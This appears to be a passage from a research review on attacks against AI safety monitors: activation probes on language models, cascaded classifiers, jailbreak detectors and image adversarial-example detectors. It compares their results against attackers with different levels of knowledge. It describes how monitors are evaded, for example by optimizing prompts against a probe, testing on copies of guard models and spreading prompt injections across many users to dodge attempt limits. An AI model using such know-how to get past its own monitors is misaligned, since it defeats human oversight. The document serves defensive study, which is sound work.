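| "Shirt" | Fits neither class | Nothing agrees with anything else |
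| "Shirt" | Fits "boot" | The explanation looks sensible but contradicts the label, unless it could fit both |

The images in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment belong in the last row, since their maps still highlighted the same things as the originals' maps. A reviewer who checks only that the map covers the object would approve these images, though most of them should be detectable from the predicted label alone.

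How much the attacker has to get right depends on the reviewer's expertise. Somebody with none may accept any combination of prediction and explanation. A person who can't diagnose a skin lesion but knows that dark spots matter will expect the explanation to highlight them. Vadillo and colleagues argue that an expert can be misled only through ambiguity, for example when a photograph contains two objects and the explanation highlights the less important one. This follows largely from their definition of an expert as someone who recognises a wrong answer. Real experts are sometimes unsure, and the framework includes no experiments on how often a persuasive explanation would sway them.

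### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed adversarial images from 20 ImageNet classes to paid online workers and asked whether the network's label was relevant. Workers agreed with 22 per cent of the labels when they saw the whole image, and with 31 per cent when they saw only the eight regions picked out by LIME, an explanation method. Stock and Cisse say that explanations soften the effect of the errors because users find the labels more reasonable. This is a problem for detecting attacks, where users need to doubt those labels. But the workers saw the explanation instead of the image, so agreement may have risen partly because the parts of the image that contradicted the label were hidden.

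Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They asked 160 people to predict which of two labels a ResNet-50 classifier had given to a photograph. Some were "natural adversarial images", unaltered photographs that the classifier confidently got wrong. The coefficients of their statistical model imply the following accuracy for a typical participant.

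| Explanation shown | Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image | Classifier right, ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 97% |
| Attribution maps | 49% | 95% |
| Example images | 35% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 88% |

Without help, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label images as they did. Attribution maps nearly doubled their accuracy on images the classifier got wrong, to 49 per cent, but slightly reduced it on images the classifier got right. With two options to choose from, 49 per cent is no better than guessing. Folke and colleagues describe the benefit of maps on adversarial images as about four times that of examples, but their coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, suggest it was closer to twice. No attacker had tried to make these maps misleading.

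Dishonest explanations do mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 online workers gave 3,500 judgements on whether a classifier had labelled the sentiment of a film review correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of the workers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) ran a similar test on more than 200 participants, using explanations written by language models. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. The effect was strongest on hard tasks, and among participants who were younger, had less formal education or already had high trust in AI. In both experiments the researchers manipulated the explanation directly, which is easier than finding an input that makes an honest method produce a misleading explanation.

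An attacker who must also mislead the explanation can be easier to detect. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020), online workers tried to tell altered images from unaltered ones. They did little better than chance on ordinary adversarial images, but significantly better when the attacker had also made the explanation consistent with the wrong label, because this took changes large enough to see. Zhang and colleagues' images, by contrast, stayed within a fixed limit on pixel changes. The difference may come from how tightly each system ties its explanation to its answer, but none of these experiments compared the two systems under the same attack or showed reviewers the misleading explanation beside the altered image.

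## Probes that watch the activations of language models

Companies now run probes on the live traffic of large language models. In 2026, probes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI performed nearly as well as much larger text classifiers, or better, on some tests. Of the three companies, only Anthropic reported an extended test by people paid to get past the monitored system. In two academic studies where the attackers had complete knowledge of the detector, one probe missed about half of their prompts, and a detector that follows prompts from layer to layer missed 15 to 24 per cent.

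### What changes when the input is text

Prompts have no equivalent of the budget ε that limits changes to a photograph. Researchers therefore measure attacks on language models by the share of forbidden requests the model answers, or by how many attempts or hours an attack takes to succeed.

The attacker is usually a customer who sends prompts through the company's interface and reads the responses. He has neither the model's weights nor its activations, and notices the monitor only when it blocks something. He may still know how the monitor works, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published their designs. If he does, he is a gray-box attacker who knows the detector's design but not its parameters or the weights of f. Most attackers in the image experiments had the weights of f.

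If a model's weights are open, anyone can download it, record its activations and train a copy of the probe. An attacker who only wants forbidden text can run the model without a monitor. The monitor still matters when the attacker targets a copy that someone else runs. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that another person's AI assistant will follow them.

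### How a probe scores a conversation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes new activations for each one. Let ψ_t be the list of activations that the probe reads at token t. A linear probe computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b and p_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score z_t can be any number, and p_t converts it into a probability that the text is harmful.

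Single tokens make noisy evidence, since a harmless chemistry question may contain one alarming word. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore average the scores of the last 16 tokens during training. In use they switch to a moving average, which needs only one stored number:

a_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · a_{t−1},

where s_t is the newest score and α sets how quickly old scores fade. The invented example below uses probabilities as scores, α = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 0.6.

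| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Text A, moving average | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Text B, score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Text B, moving average | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Text A has the highest single score but never sets off the alarm. Text B sets it off at the fifth token, when the model may still be writing its answer.

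The labels cause another difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may open with a harmless greeting. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the greeting a low score. They instead weight the error at each token by

exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k/τ),

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The greeting then hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate on whichever token came closest to a false alarm. Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers left out either the weighting or the smoothing.

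How a probe combines its scores matters most in long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts, because the harmless sentences outweighed the few harmful ones. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed under 2 per cent, but it flagged 14 per cent of long ordinary prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about computer security.

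### A cheap probe in front of an expensive classifier

A second language model that reads the conversation is often a better judge than a probe, but running one on every exchange is expensive. Many systems therefore use a cascade, in which the probe reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost as

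C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. An exchange that the probe passes on is not yet refused, so the probe can afford many false alarms.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine the stages differently. In Anthropic's system, an exchange whose probe score exceeds a threshold gets a final score of

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

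Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold are accepted, those above the upper one are rejected, and a language model classifies the rest. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

A cascade can be more accurate than either stage alone because the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than the scores of two text classifiers agreed with each other. However, an attacker whose input scores low enough on the probe never faces the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may open up new attacks, and that good results on a fixed set of prompts may not hold against people who search for inputs the probe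 misses.

### Three systems of 2026

Anthropic's system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's probe screens for requests to carry out cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which also screens for cyber misuse, mainly in long sessions where the model works as an agent and uses software tools.

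| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Probe for Gemini | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model watched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Beam, 501 billion parameters |
| Text covered | Prompt and answer | Prompt only | Prompt, reasoning, answer and tool use |
| Layers read | All | One in the middle | Layer 26 |
| Training data | Synthetic exchanges, each with one label | Short prompts and conversations, no very long prompts | 1.04 million labelled passages |
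| False alarms | Cascade refused 0.05% of real traffic | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts | 5.4% of harmless test sessions |
| Misses | One serious failure in 198,000 attempts | 2–42%, depending on the kind of attack | 6.9% of harmful passages |
| Cost | Cascade costs 1/40 of a classifier that reads everything | Under 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor | 0.6–4.8% lower output with 64 users |

The error rates are not comparable across columns because each company chose its own forbidden topics, test prompts and threshold, and Anthropic's figures are for a complete cascade.

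#### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's probe worked better when it read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 than when it read fewer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, around 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe. With thresholds that refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, this probe almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Sonnet 4, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

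The probe needs little compute even at this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

For one month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the complete cascade on real traffic without enforcing its refusals. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the true false-positive rate could be lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the cascade adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

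#### The probe for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of the training data because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They looked for a probe design that would work on long prompts after training on short ones. The probe they selected gives each token a learned weight, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written instructions to judge the same prompts.

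| Prompts | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly flagged** | | |
| Short, ordinary | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless, about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, ordinary | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

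Compared with Flash, the probe missed fewer attacks in long prompts and fewer known jailbreaks, although its training data contained neither. It wrongly flagged slightly more long ordinary prompts. It did much worse when an attack developed over several turns or came from automated red-teaming. A single error rate for this probe would therefore depend mostly on the mix of attacks. The paper's summary measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy customers.

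#### Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues divide each session into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label every passage separately. Their probe compresses each token's 5,120 activations to 64 numbers and passes them to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the session. The full probe found 93.1 per cent of the harmful passages, while a version without this summary found 83 per cent.

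Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor, found 72.7 per cent of the harmful passages, fewer than the probe. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages, 10.8 per cent against 7.2. Both monitors had thresholds chosen to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a separate set. They performed similarly on whole sessions. The probe caught 94.1 per cent of harmful sessions with a false-positive rate of 5.4 per cent, and Kimi K3 caught 92.6 per cent with a rate of 5.9 per cent. At this setting, the probe's main advantage is in finding where the harm occurs, which helps a system stop one action without ending the session. With thresholds set to flag 1 per cent of harmless sessions, the probe also caught more of the harmful ones, 80 per cent against 65.

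The labelling also favours the probe. The same automated procedure, built on language models, labelled both the training and the test passages. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled this way, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On a public set of single requests labelled by others, the probe caught 78.7 per cent and Kimi K3 caught 75.5 per cent, but the probe's false-positive rate was about twice Kimi K3's.

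With the stricter thresholds, the probe caught 92 per cent of harmful sessions from the company's own synthetic campaign but only 73 per cent of those from deployment. The looser thresholds produced false alarms in 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users. Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole, wrongly flagged 0.03 per cent of them.

The probe slowed the model's output by 4.8 per cent with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's four graphics processors. When the probe had a fifth processor to itself, the slowdown was only 0.6 per cent. But the company then pays for five processors instead of four, so output per processor falls by about a fifth.

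### Whether the attackers could adapt to the probe

Reflection AI tested the probe on attacks found by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 15,507 attempts on Beam, and 1,282 of them (8.27 per cent) succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful sessions with the probe switched on, it flagged all but 87, which lowers the success rate to 0.56 per cent.

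The attacks they call adaptive had been adapted only to Beam. Shade attacked the model without the probe and got no feedback from the probe, so it was an attacker unaware of the detector. The replay shows that attacks good at fooling Beam usually leave signs that the probe recognises. It does not show how many would succeed if Shade had seen the probe's decisions.

A persistent attacker would also care less about the success rate per attempt than about whether any attempt succeeds. Shade's attacks targeted 88 kinds of forbidden behaviour and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. With the probe, 16 of these still had at least one unflagged success. AmI, the face-recognition detector, had the same problem.

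Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They present the probe as an addition that takes little compute and supplements other measures, including action against individual users.

Anthropic's test most closely matches a real customer's situation. Red-teamers attacked the complete cascade through the normal interface, for rewards of up to $35,000, and could change their approach after each response. They tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got all eight answered in that much detail.

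One failure in 198,000 attempts is too few to show how much the probe contributed. An earlier cascade, with a small language model in place of the probe, had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, one would expect between one and two in 198,000, so the new system could be equally robust and simply use less computation. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the reward programme, with much effort and automated tools, found attacks on the earlier cascade that worked on all the questions. The red-teamers in the main test had no access to activations or to the probe's score, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker who has the model's weights.

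### A probe against an attacker who knew everything

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested that stronger attacker in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of prompt injection. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers, played a customer-service assistant for an invented company. The attacks told it to ignore its instructions. A linear classifier on layer 24 had an AUC of 0.993, even though the harmless test questions used vocabulary similar to that of the attacks. An off-the-shelf text classifier had an AUC of 0.709.

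Then they gave the attacker access to the model, the monitored layer and the detector's score. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the probe caught only 47.5 per cent of the new attacks, down from 100 per cent of the original ones, and the model still followed the attacker's instructions. The text classifier caught 62.5 per cent of the original attacks and 60 per cent of the new ones.

The text classifier kept its performance partly because nobody was attacking it. Evading this probe did not automatically mean evading a different kind of detector, which supports using the two together, but the experiment doesn't show that text classifiers are more robust than probes. All four detection rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which would fit a test of only 40 prompts. In that case, the text classifier missed just one more prompt than before. Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as an additional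 signal that takes little computation, not as a defence on its own.

This attacker knew more than the customer in Anthropic's test and more than a partly informed attacker would. The drop to 47.5 per cent therefore shows what can happen when everything leaks, and the loss could be smaller if the attacker knows only the design.

### Following a prompt through the layers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that detectors that check one fixed layer fail because an attacker can make that layer look normal and leave the signs of the attack in other layers. Their detector, MTK, follows each prompt from the first layer to the last. Carrara and colleagues did something similar for images, but used distances to each class where MTK uses ranks.

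The defender collects 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts as references and records their activations. For each new prompt, MTK does the following:

1. In every layer, it sorts the 1,600 references by their distance from the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest harmless references and averages their positions in the sorted list.
3. It joins the averages from all layers into one list, the prompt's trajectory.
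4. An anomaly detector, trained only on trajectories of harmless prompts, rejects the prompt if its trajectory is unusual.

Suppose, to simplify, that MTK used only the nearest harmless reference. An ordinary prompt might have the positions 1, 1, 2, 1 in four layers, because harmless references surround it in every layer. A jailbreak might have 3, 40, 25, 2, because it starts from a harmful request. Its neighbours in the middle layers are therefore mostly harmful, and it moves closer to the harmless prompts as the model shifts towards answering. MTK doesn't need jailbreaks for training.

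On Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, MTK's average AUC over ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94. In a separate test on one of these kinds, MTK caught 95 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. A rival detector that uses a language model to judge the prompt flagged 55 per cent of these. It helped that MTK's references included 200 such prompts from the same benchmark. But when the researchers gave other detectors similar examples, most of them raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks.

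Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then designed an attack for each detector, using full knowledge of the model and the detector. The thresholds were set for a target false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

| Detector | Signal | Caught, Llama 2 | Caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a "refusal" direction in selected layers | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Position relative to a learned safe region in one layer | 0% | 0% |
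| HSF | Small classifier on the last layer | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | Ranks of neighbours in all layers | 76% | 85% |

The four older detectors failed almost completely, much as single attribution methods did when attackers targeted them directly. MTK did far better, but ranks change in jumps and have no gradient, so the attacker had to optimize a substitute objective that only roughly corresponds to a low rank. X-Ensemble's random forest had the same kind of protection, which fails once someone finds a better substitute.

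The paper also reports that, on Llama 2, at most 19 per cent of attacks both worked and escaped detection. This figure is the success rate multiplied by the share of attacks that MTK missed, which is correct if MTK was equally likely to miss successful and failed attacks. The true figure could be higher if MTK missed successful attacks more often. In one setting, 38 per cent of attacks worked and MTK missed 48 per cent of attacks. The product is 18 per cent, but up to 38 per cent could have both worked and escaped. The experiment needs repeating on newer models, with a direct count of the attacks that did both.

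### Whether a probe explains anything

The argument for using explanations in a detector was that an attack should look abnormal inside the network. Anthropic makes a similar argument for probes, comparing their readings to the model's "gut intuitions" and saying that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs. But a probe returns a single number. It can show at which token that number rose, as the Iris probe does, but not the reason it rose.

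A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, Wen and colleagues took cases in which the model obeyed an attack and replaced the activations of the last prompt token, in one layer, with the average from cases in which it had refused. They then let the model continue and counted how often it now refused.

| Layer | Answers changed to refusals | AUC of a detector on this layer |
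|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.888 |
| 24 | 90% | 0.993 |
| 36 | 88% | 0.892 |

A probe on layer 1 can recognise most attacks, yet changing that layer has almost no effect on what the model does. The probe detects traces of the attack in the wording. When the attacker replaced letters with similar-looking numbers, it caught only 13 per cent of the attacks, while the probes on layers 24 and 36 caught all of them.

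Wen and colleagues conclude that the best layer for detection is the one with the most influence over the decision. The evidence for this is thin, since layer 36 has nearly as much influence as layer 24 but is no better than layer 1 at separating attacks from similar harmless questions. They note that some late layers also respond to less specific replacements, which makes their influence harder to interpret. Replacing layer 24 also had much less effect outside their main scenario, changing only 12 per cent of the answers on more varied attacks from two public collections.

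Detecting an attack is also different from predicting whether it will succeed. In tests with a model working as an agent, a probe perfectly detected whether a tool's output contained an injection, but probes for predicting whether the agent would follow the injection had AUCs of only 0.72 and 0.54 on two benchmarks.

The attack on the layer-24 probe is the most direct evidence on whether probes are explanations. For about half of the prompts, the attacker lowered the probe's score and the model still obeyed, so the probe was detecting something that usually accompanies obedience but isn't necessary for it. On this evidence, a probe is best described as a classifier with access to the model's activations. This access is useful because reading activations takes little compute and leads to different mistakes from those of a text classifier, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a true explanation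 of the model's decision might.

Some methods try to get more than a score from activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once and which people can often name. A probe on these features could list the ones that raised its score. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that such probes also detect better than probes on raw activations when little computing power is available at inference. When more is available, the paper recommends asking the model about the text before probing its activations.

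Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* trains language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one test, an oracle uncovered a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. Such an answer would give a reviewer much more information than a probe's score. But the oracle is itself a trained network, so an attacker who can change the activations may be able to change its answer.

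## How much protection partial secrecy gives

A detector that fails against an attacker who knows everything about it may still be useful while part of it stays secret. The few experiments that compared several levels of knowledge suggest that hiding a detector's design helps a great deal, but hiding only its parameters helps little because an attacker who knows the design can train a good copy. Secret parameters help more if they force the attacker to test inputs on the defender's system, where the defender can count the attempts and block the attacker.

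### The secrecy gap

Let T₀, T₁ and T₂ be a detector's true-positive rates against unaware, partly informed and fully informed attackers, all at the same threshold. The secrecy gap is

G = T₀ − T₂ = (T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂).

Hiding the design gains the defender T₀ − T₁. If the attacker already knows the design, hiding the parameters gains the defender T₁ − T₂. For the prompt-injection probe of Wen and colleagues, G was 52.5 percentage points, but T₁ is unknown, so neither difference can be calculated.

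An attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge, so if every attacker used the best attack available to him, T₁ would never exceed T₀, and T₂ would never exceed T₁. Experiments test particular attacks, which may not be the best ones, and a better attack by the fully informed attacker would widen the measured gap. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean the detector works well, since a detector that never detects an attack has a gap of zero.

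Many papers give no figure for T₂, and even more give none for T₁. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals, uses only published jailbreaks and excludes attackers who adapt to the detector. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, says it is common to test only the two extremes of attacker knowledge, although he thinks attackers in between may be more realistic.

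### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested all three levels of attacker knowledge on ten detectors from seven papers, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the detectors trained a network to recognise adversarial images. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or activations, or checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

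Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99 per cent of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of ordinary images.

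Fully informed attackers beat all ten detectors. Five required no larger changes to the images than an attack without a detector, three required slightly larger changes, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows results for three detectors on MNIST. An attack succeeded if the image got the wrong label and passed the detector.

| Detector | Unaware: caught | Partly informed: succeeded | Fully informed: succeeded | Mean ℓ2 change, fully informed |
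|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% | 98% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Random dropout | 75% | 90% | 98% | 3.68 |

Without a detector, the mean change was 2.05. For the extra-class detector, T₁ was at most 2 per cent, so hiding the design added at least 96 percentage points of protection and hiding the parameters added at most 2. The partly informed attacker also lacked the defender's training data and trained his copy on a separate half of the dataset.

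The attacker had to change the images more, by 5.3 on average instead of 2.26. But an attacker without the classifier's weights had to change them by 5.1 even when there was no detector, so nearly all of the increase came from hiding the classifier.

In another test, the attacker knew the classifier and lacked only the parameters of the detector that uses inner layers. On MNIST, 84 per cent of the images built to evade the attacker's own copy of the detector also evaded the real one. Making the images more strongly adversarial raised this to 98 per cent. The changes to the images had to be 28 per cent larger, but were still invisible.

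Keeping the training data secret gave no better protection to a third type of detector, which measures how close an image's activations are to those of training images with the same label. The attacker built his own version of the detector from 5 per cent of the training data, none of which the defender had used, and his attack succeeded without larger changes to the images.

Random dropout resisted attack best. It runs the image through the network many times with random units switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with full knowledge failed because the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images, but with a better objective they succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, secrecy would have seemed to give much less protection.

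Even a fully informed attacker can't know the random choices in advance, so his image has to work for most of them. On CIFAR-10, this made the necessary changes to the image about five times as large, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten methods that was not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for research.

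### What later tests confirmed

Rojas tested four newer detectors against attackers who didn't know about the detector and attackers who knew everything about it. Two of the detectors model the classifier's activations, and one uses a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. The fourth, his own, trains ten small networks to imitate a larger network's features on ordinary images, then rejects images on which they fail to imitate it.

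On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the fully informed attacker had a very high success rate against every detector tested. On SVHN, he succeeded about 20 per cent of the time against Rojas's detector and almost always against the others. On MNIST, he failed against all four.

The MNIST result seems to contradict the 2017 study, but some attacks may have failed because the classifier itself was hard to fool with small changes to each pixel. Rojas let each pixel change by at most a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25 of 255 levels. Standard attacks left his MNIST classifier 96 per cent accurate with a limit of 16 levels and 22 per cent accurate with 32. Rojas also used only 20 steps and no restarts, because trying all his settings already took about 100 seconds per image. An attacker with one valuable target could easily run the attack for longer.

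For language models, the best evidence about partly informed attackers comes from Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*. They monitored Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with a probe set to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It caught 25 per cent of the harmful responses that an automated jailbreaking program obtained without trying to evade the probe. When the program could also test its prompts on a separately trained probe, the monitoring probe caught only 7 per cent.

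Keeping this probe's parameters secret therefore helped by at most 7 points. Aremu and colleagues explain that anyone who trains a probe on the same model will find nearly the same direction in its activations.

### How secrets are lost

Hiding the weights of f also gives little protection when the inputs are images. In the 2017 study, 98 per cent of adversarial images built on one undefended MNIST classifier fooled another trained on different data. Attacks on text may transfer less well. When Aremu and colleagues built jailbreak prompts on Mistral-7B and sent them to an unmonitored Qwen2.5-7B, between 12 and 32 per cent produced a harmful response, depending on the type of jailbreak. But many companies run openly released models, so an attacker often won't need to substitute a model from another family.

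*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues that keeping a model's design secret gives little protection, because attacks built against one model can also work on another, and an attacker can train a copy of the model on its answers to queries.

The number of answers an attacker needs to work out a detector depends on how much of it is secret. Each acceptance or rejection gives the attacker at most one bit of information. If he knows everything except the threshold, ten answers can locate it to within about a thousandth of its range, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Learning 5,120 probe weights to the same precision would take at least 51,200 answers. But the attacker doesn't need the exact weights if a probe he trains himself is close enough.

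A defender can watch for such copying or make it harder. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) suggests that a cloud service monitor incoming queries for signs of evasion or model extraction. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes adding randomness to the answers so that an attacker learns less from them.

Neither measure helps if the information is already public. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their monitoring systems, and anyone can download the most widely used guard models, which are language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. An attacker can test prompts on an exact copy of a guard model until one gets through, and the company that uses the model never sees the failed attempts.

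If the detector's parameters leak, retraining it from a new random start would probably give little protection. An attack built on the leaked detector would face a retrained one of the same design, and 84 to 98 per cent of the adversarial images in the 2017 study succeeded in almost exactly that situation.

### The effect of repeated attempts

A detection rate normally describes one attempt, but many attackers can try again. If the system stops each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

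1 − pⁿ.

| Attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6% | 46% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% | over 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Carlini's attack on AmI needed a median of 25 attempts. If the detector stops each attempt independently with probability p, then p²⁵ = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.973. A detector that stops 97 per cent of single attempts can therefore still fail every time against an attacker who keeps trying.

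Real attempts are not independent. Prompt injection tests show how much this matters, although they measure the resistance of a whole system rather than the performance of a detector alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with probes switched on and 200 attempts at each.

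| Model | Success, one attempt | Attempts | Success, measured | Success, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 200 | 45% | 98% |

The formula overestimates success here, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt on target i fails with probability pᵢ, the average chance of success in n attempts is 1 − mean(pᵢⁿ), which is never more than 1 − (mean pᵢ)ⁿ. The Fable results would fit a mixture in which 22 scenarios were impossible to break and attempts on the other 18 succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time. The formula can also underestimate success if the attacker learns from his failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

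A detector also helps less against an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's test, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent, a fall of 78 per cent. The number of scenarios broken at least once fell by only 42 per cent, from 31 to 18.

### Limiting attempts, withholding feedback and banning accounts

A defender can reduce the number of attempts allowed (n) as well as raise the proportion that the detector stops (p). If a detector stops 94 per cent of attempts, allowing three attempts instead of 25 lowers the attacker's chance of success from 79 to 17 per cent. The detector would have to stop 99.3 per cent of attempts to get the same result with 25 allowed.

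Banning an account after its first rejection would give more protection, because each failed attempt would lose the attacker an account. At p = 0.94, the attacker would need about 17 accounts on average. But false alarms make this rule impractical. Even at Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a harmless user who sent 1,000 messages would have a 39 per cent chance of being banned, assuming independent errors.

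If the ban came after ten rejections, that user would almost never lose the account, but an attacker would have a 46 per cent chance of success with each account. A detector that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce this to 10 per cent. In practice, false alarms are more common for people such as chemists and security researchers, so some harmless users would still risk losing their accounts.

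These limits work only if the attacker has to test his inputs on the defended system. If he has his own copy of the detector, he can fail 24 times on the copy and submit only the input that works, so the defender sees one attempt. This may be the best reason to keep a detector's parameters secret, but how much secrecy helps depends on how closely the attacker's copy matches the original.

Anthropic considers its test more favourable to attackers than real life, since real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting and risk being detected if they keep trying. However, an attacker using prompt injection can get round a limit on attempts by sending the same email to a thousand people, each with a separate AI assistant, so that no single account shows a pattern of failures.

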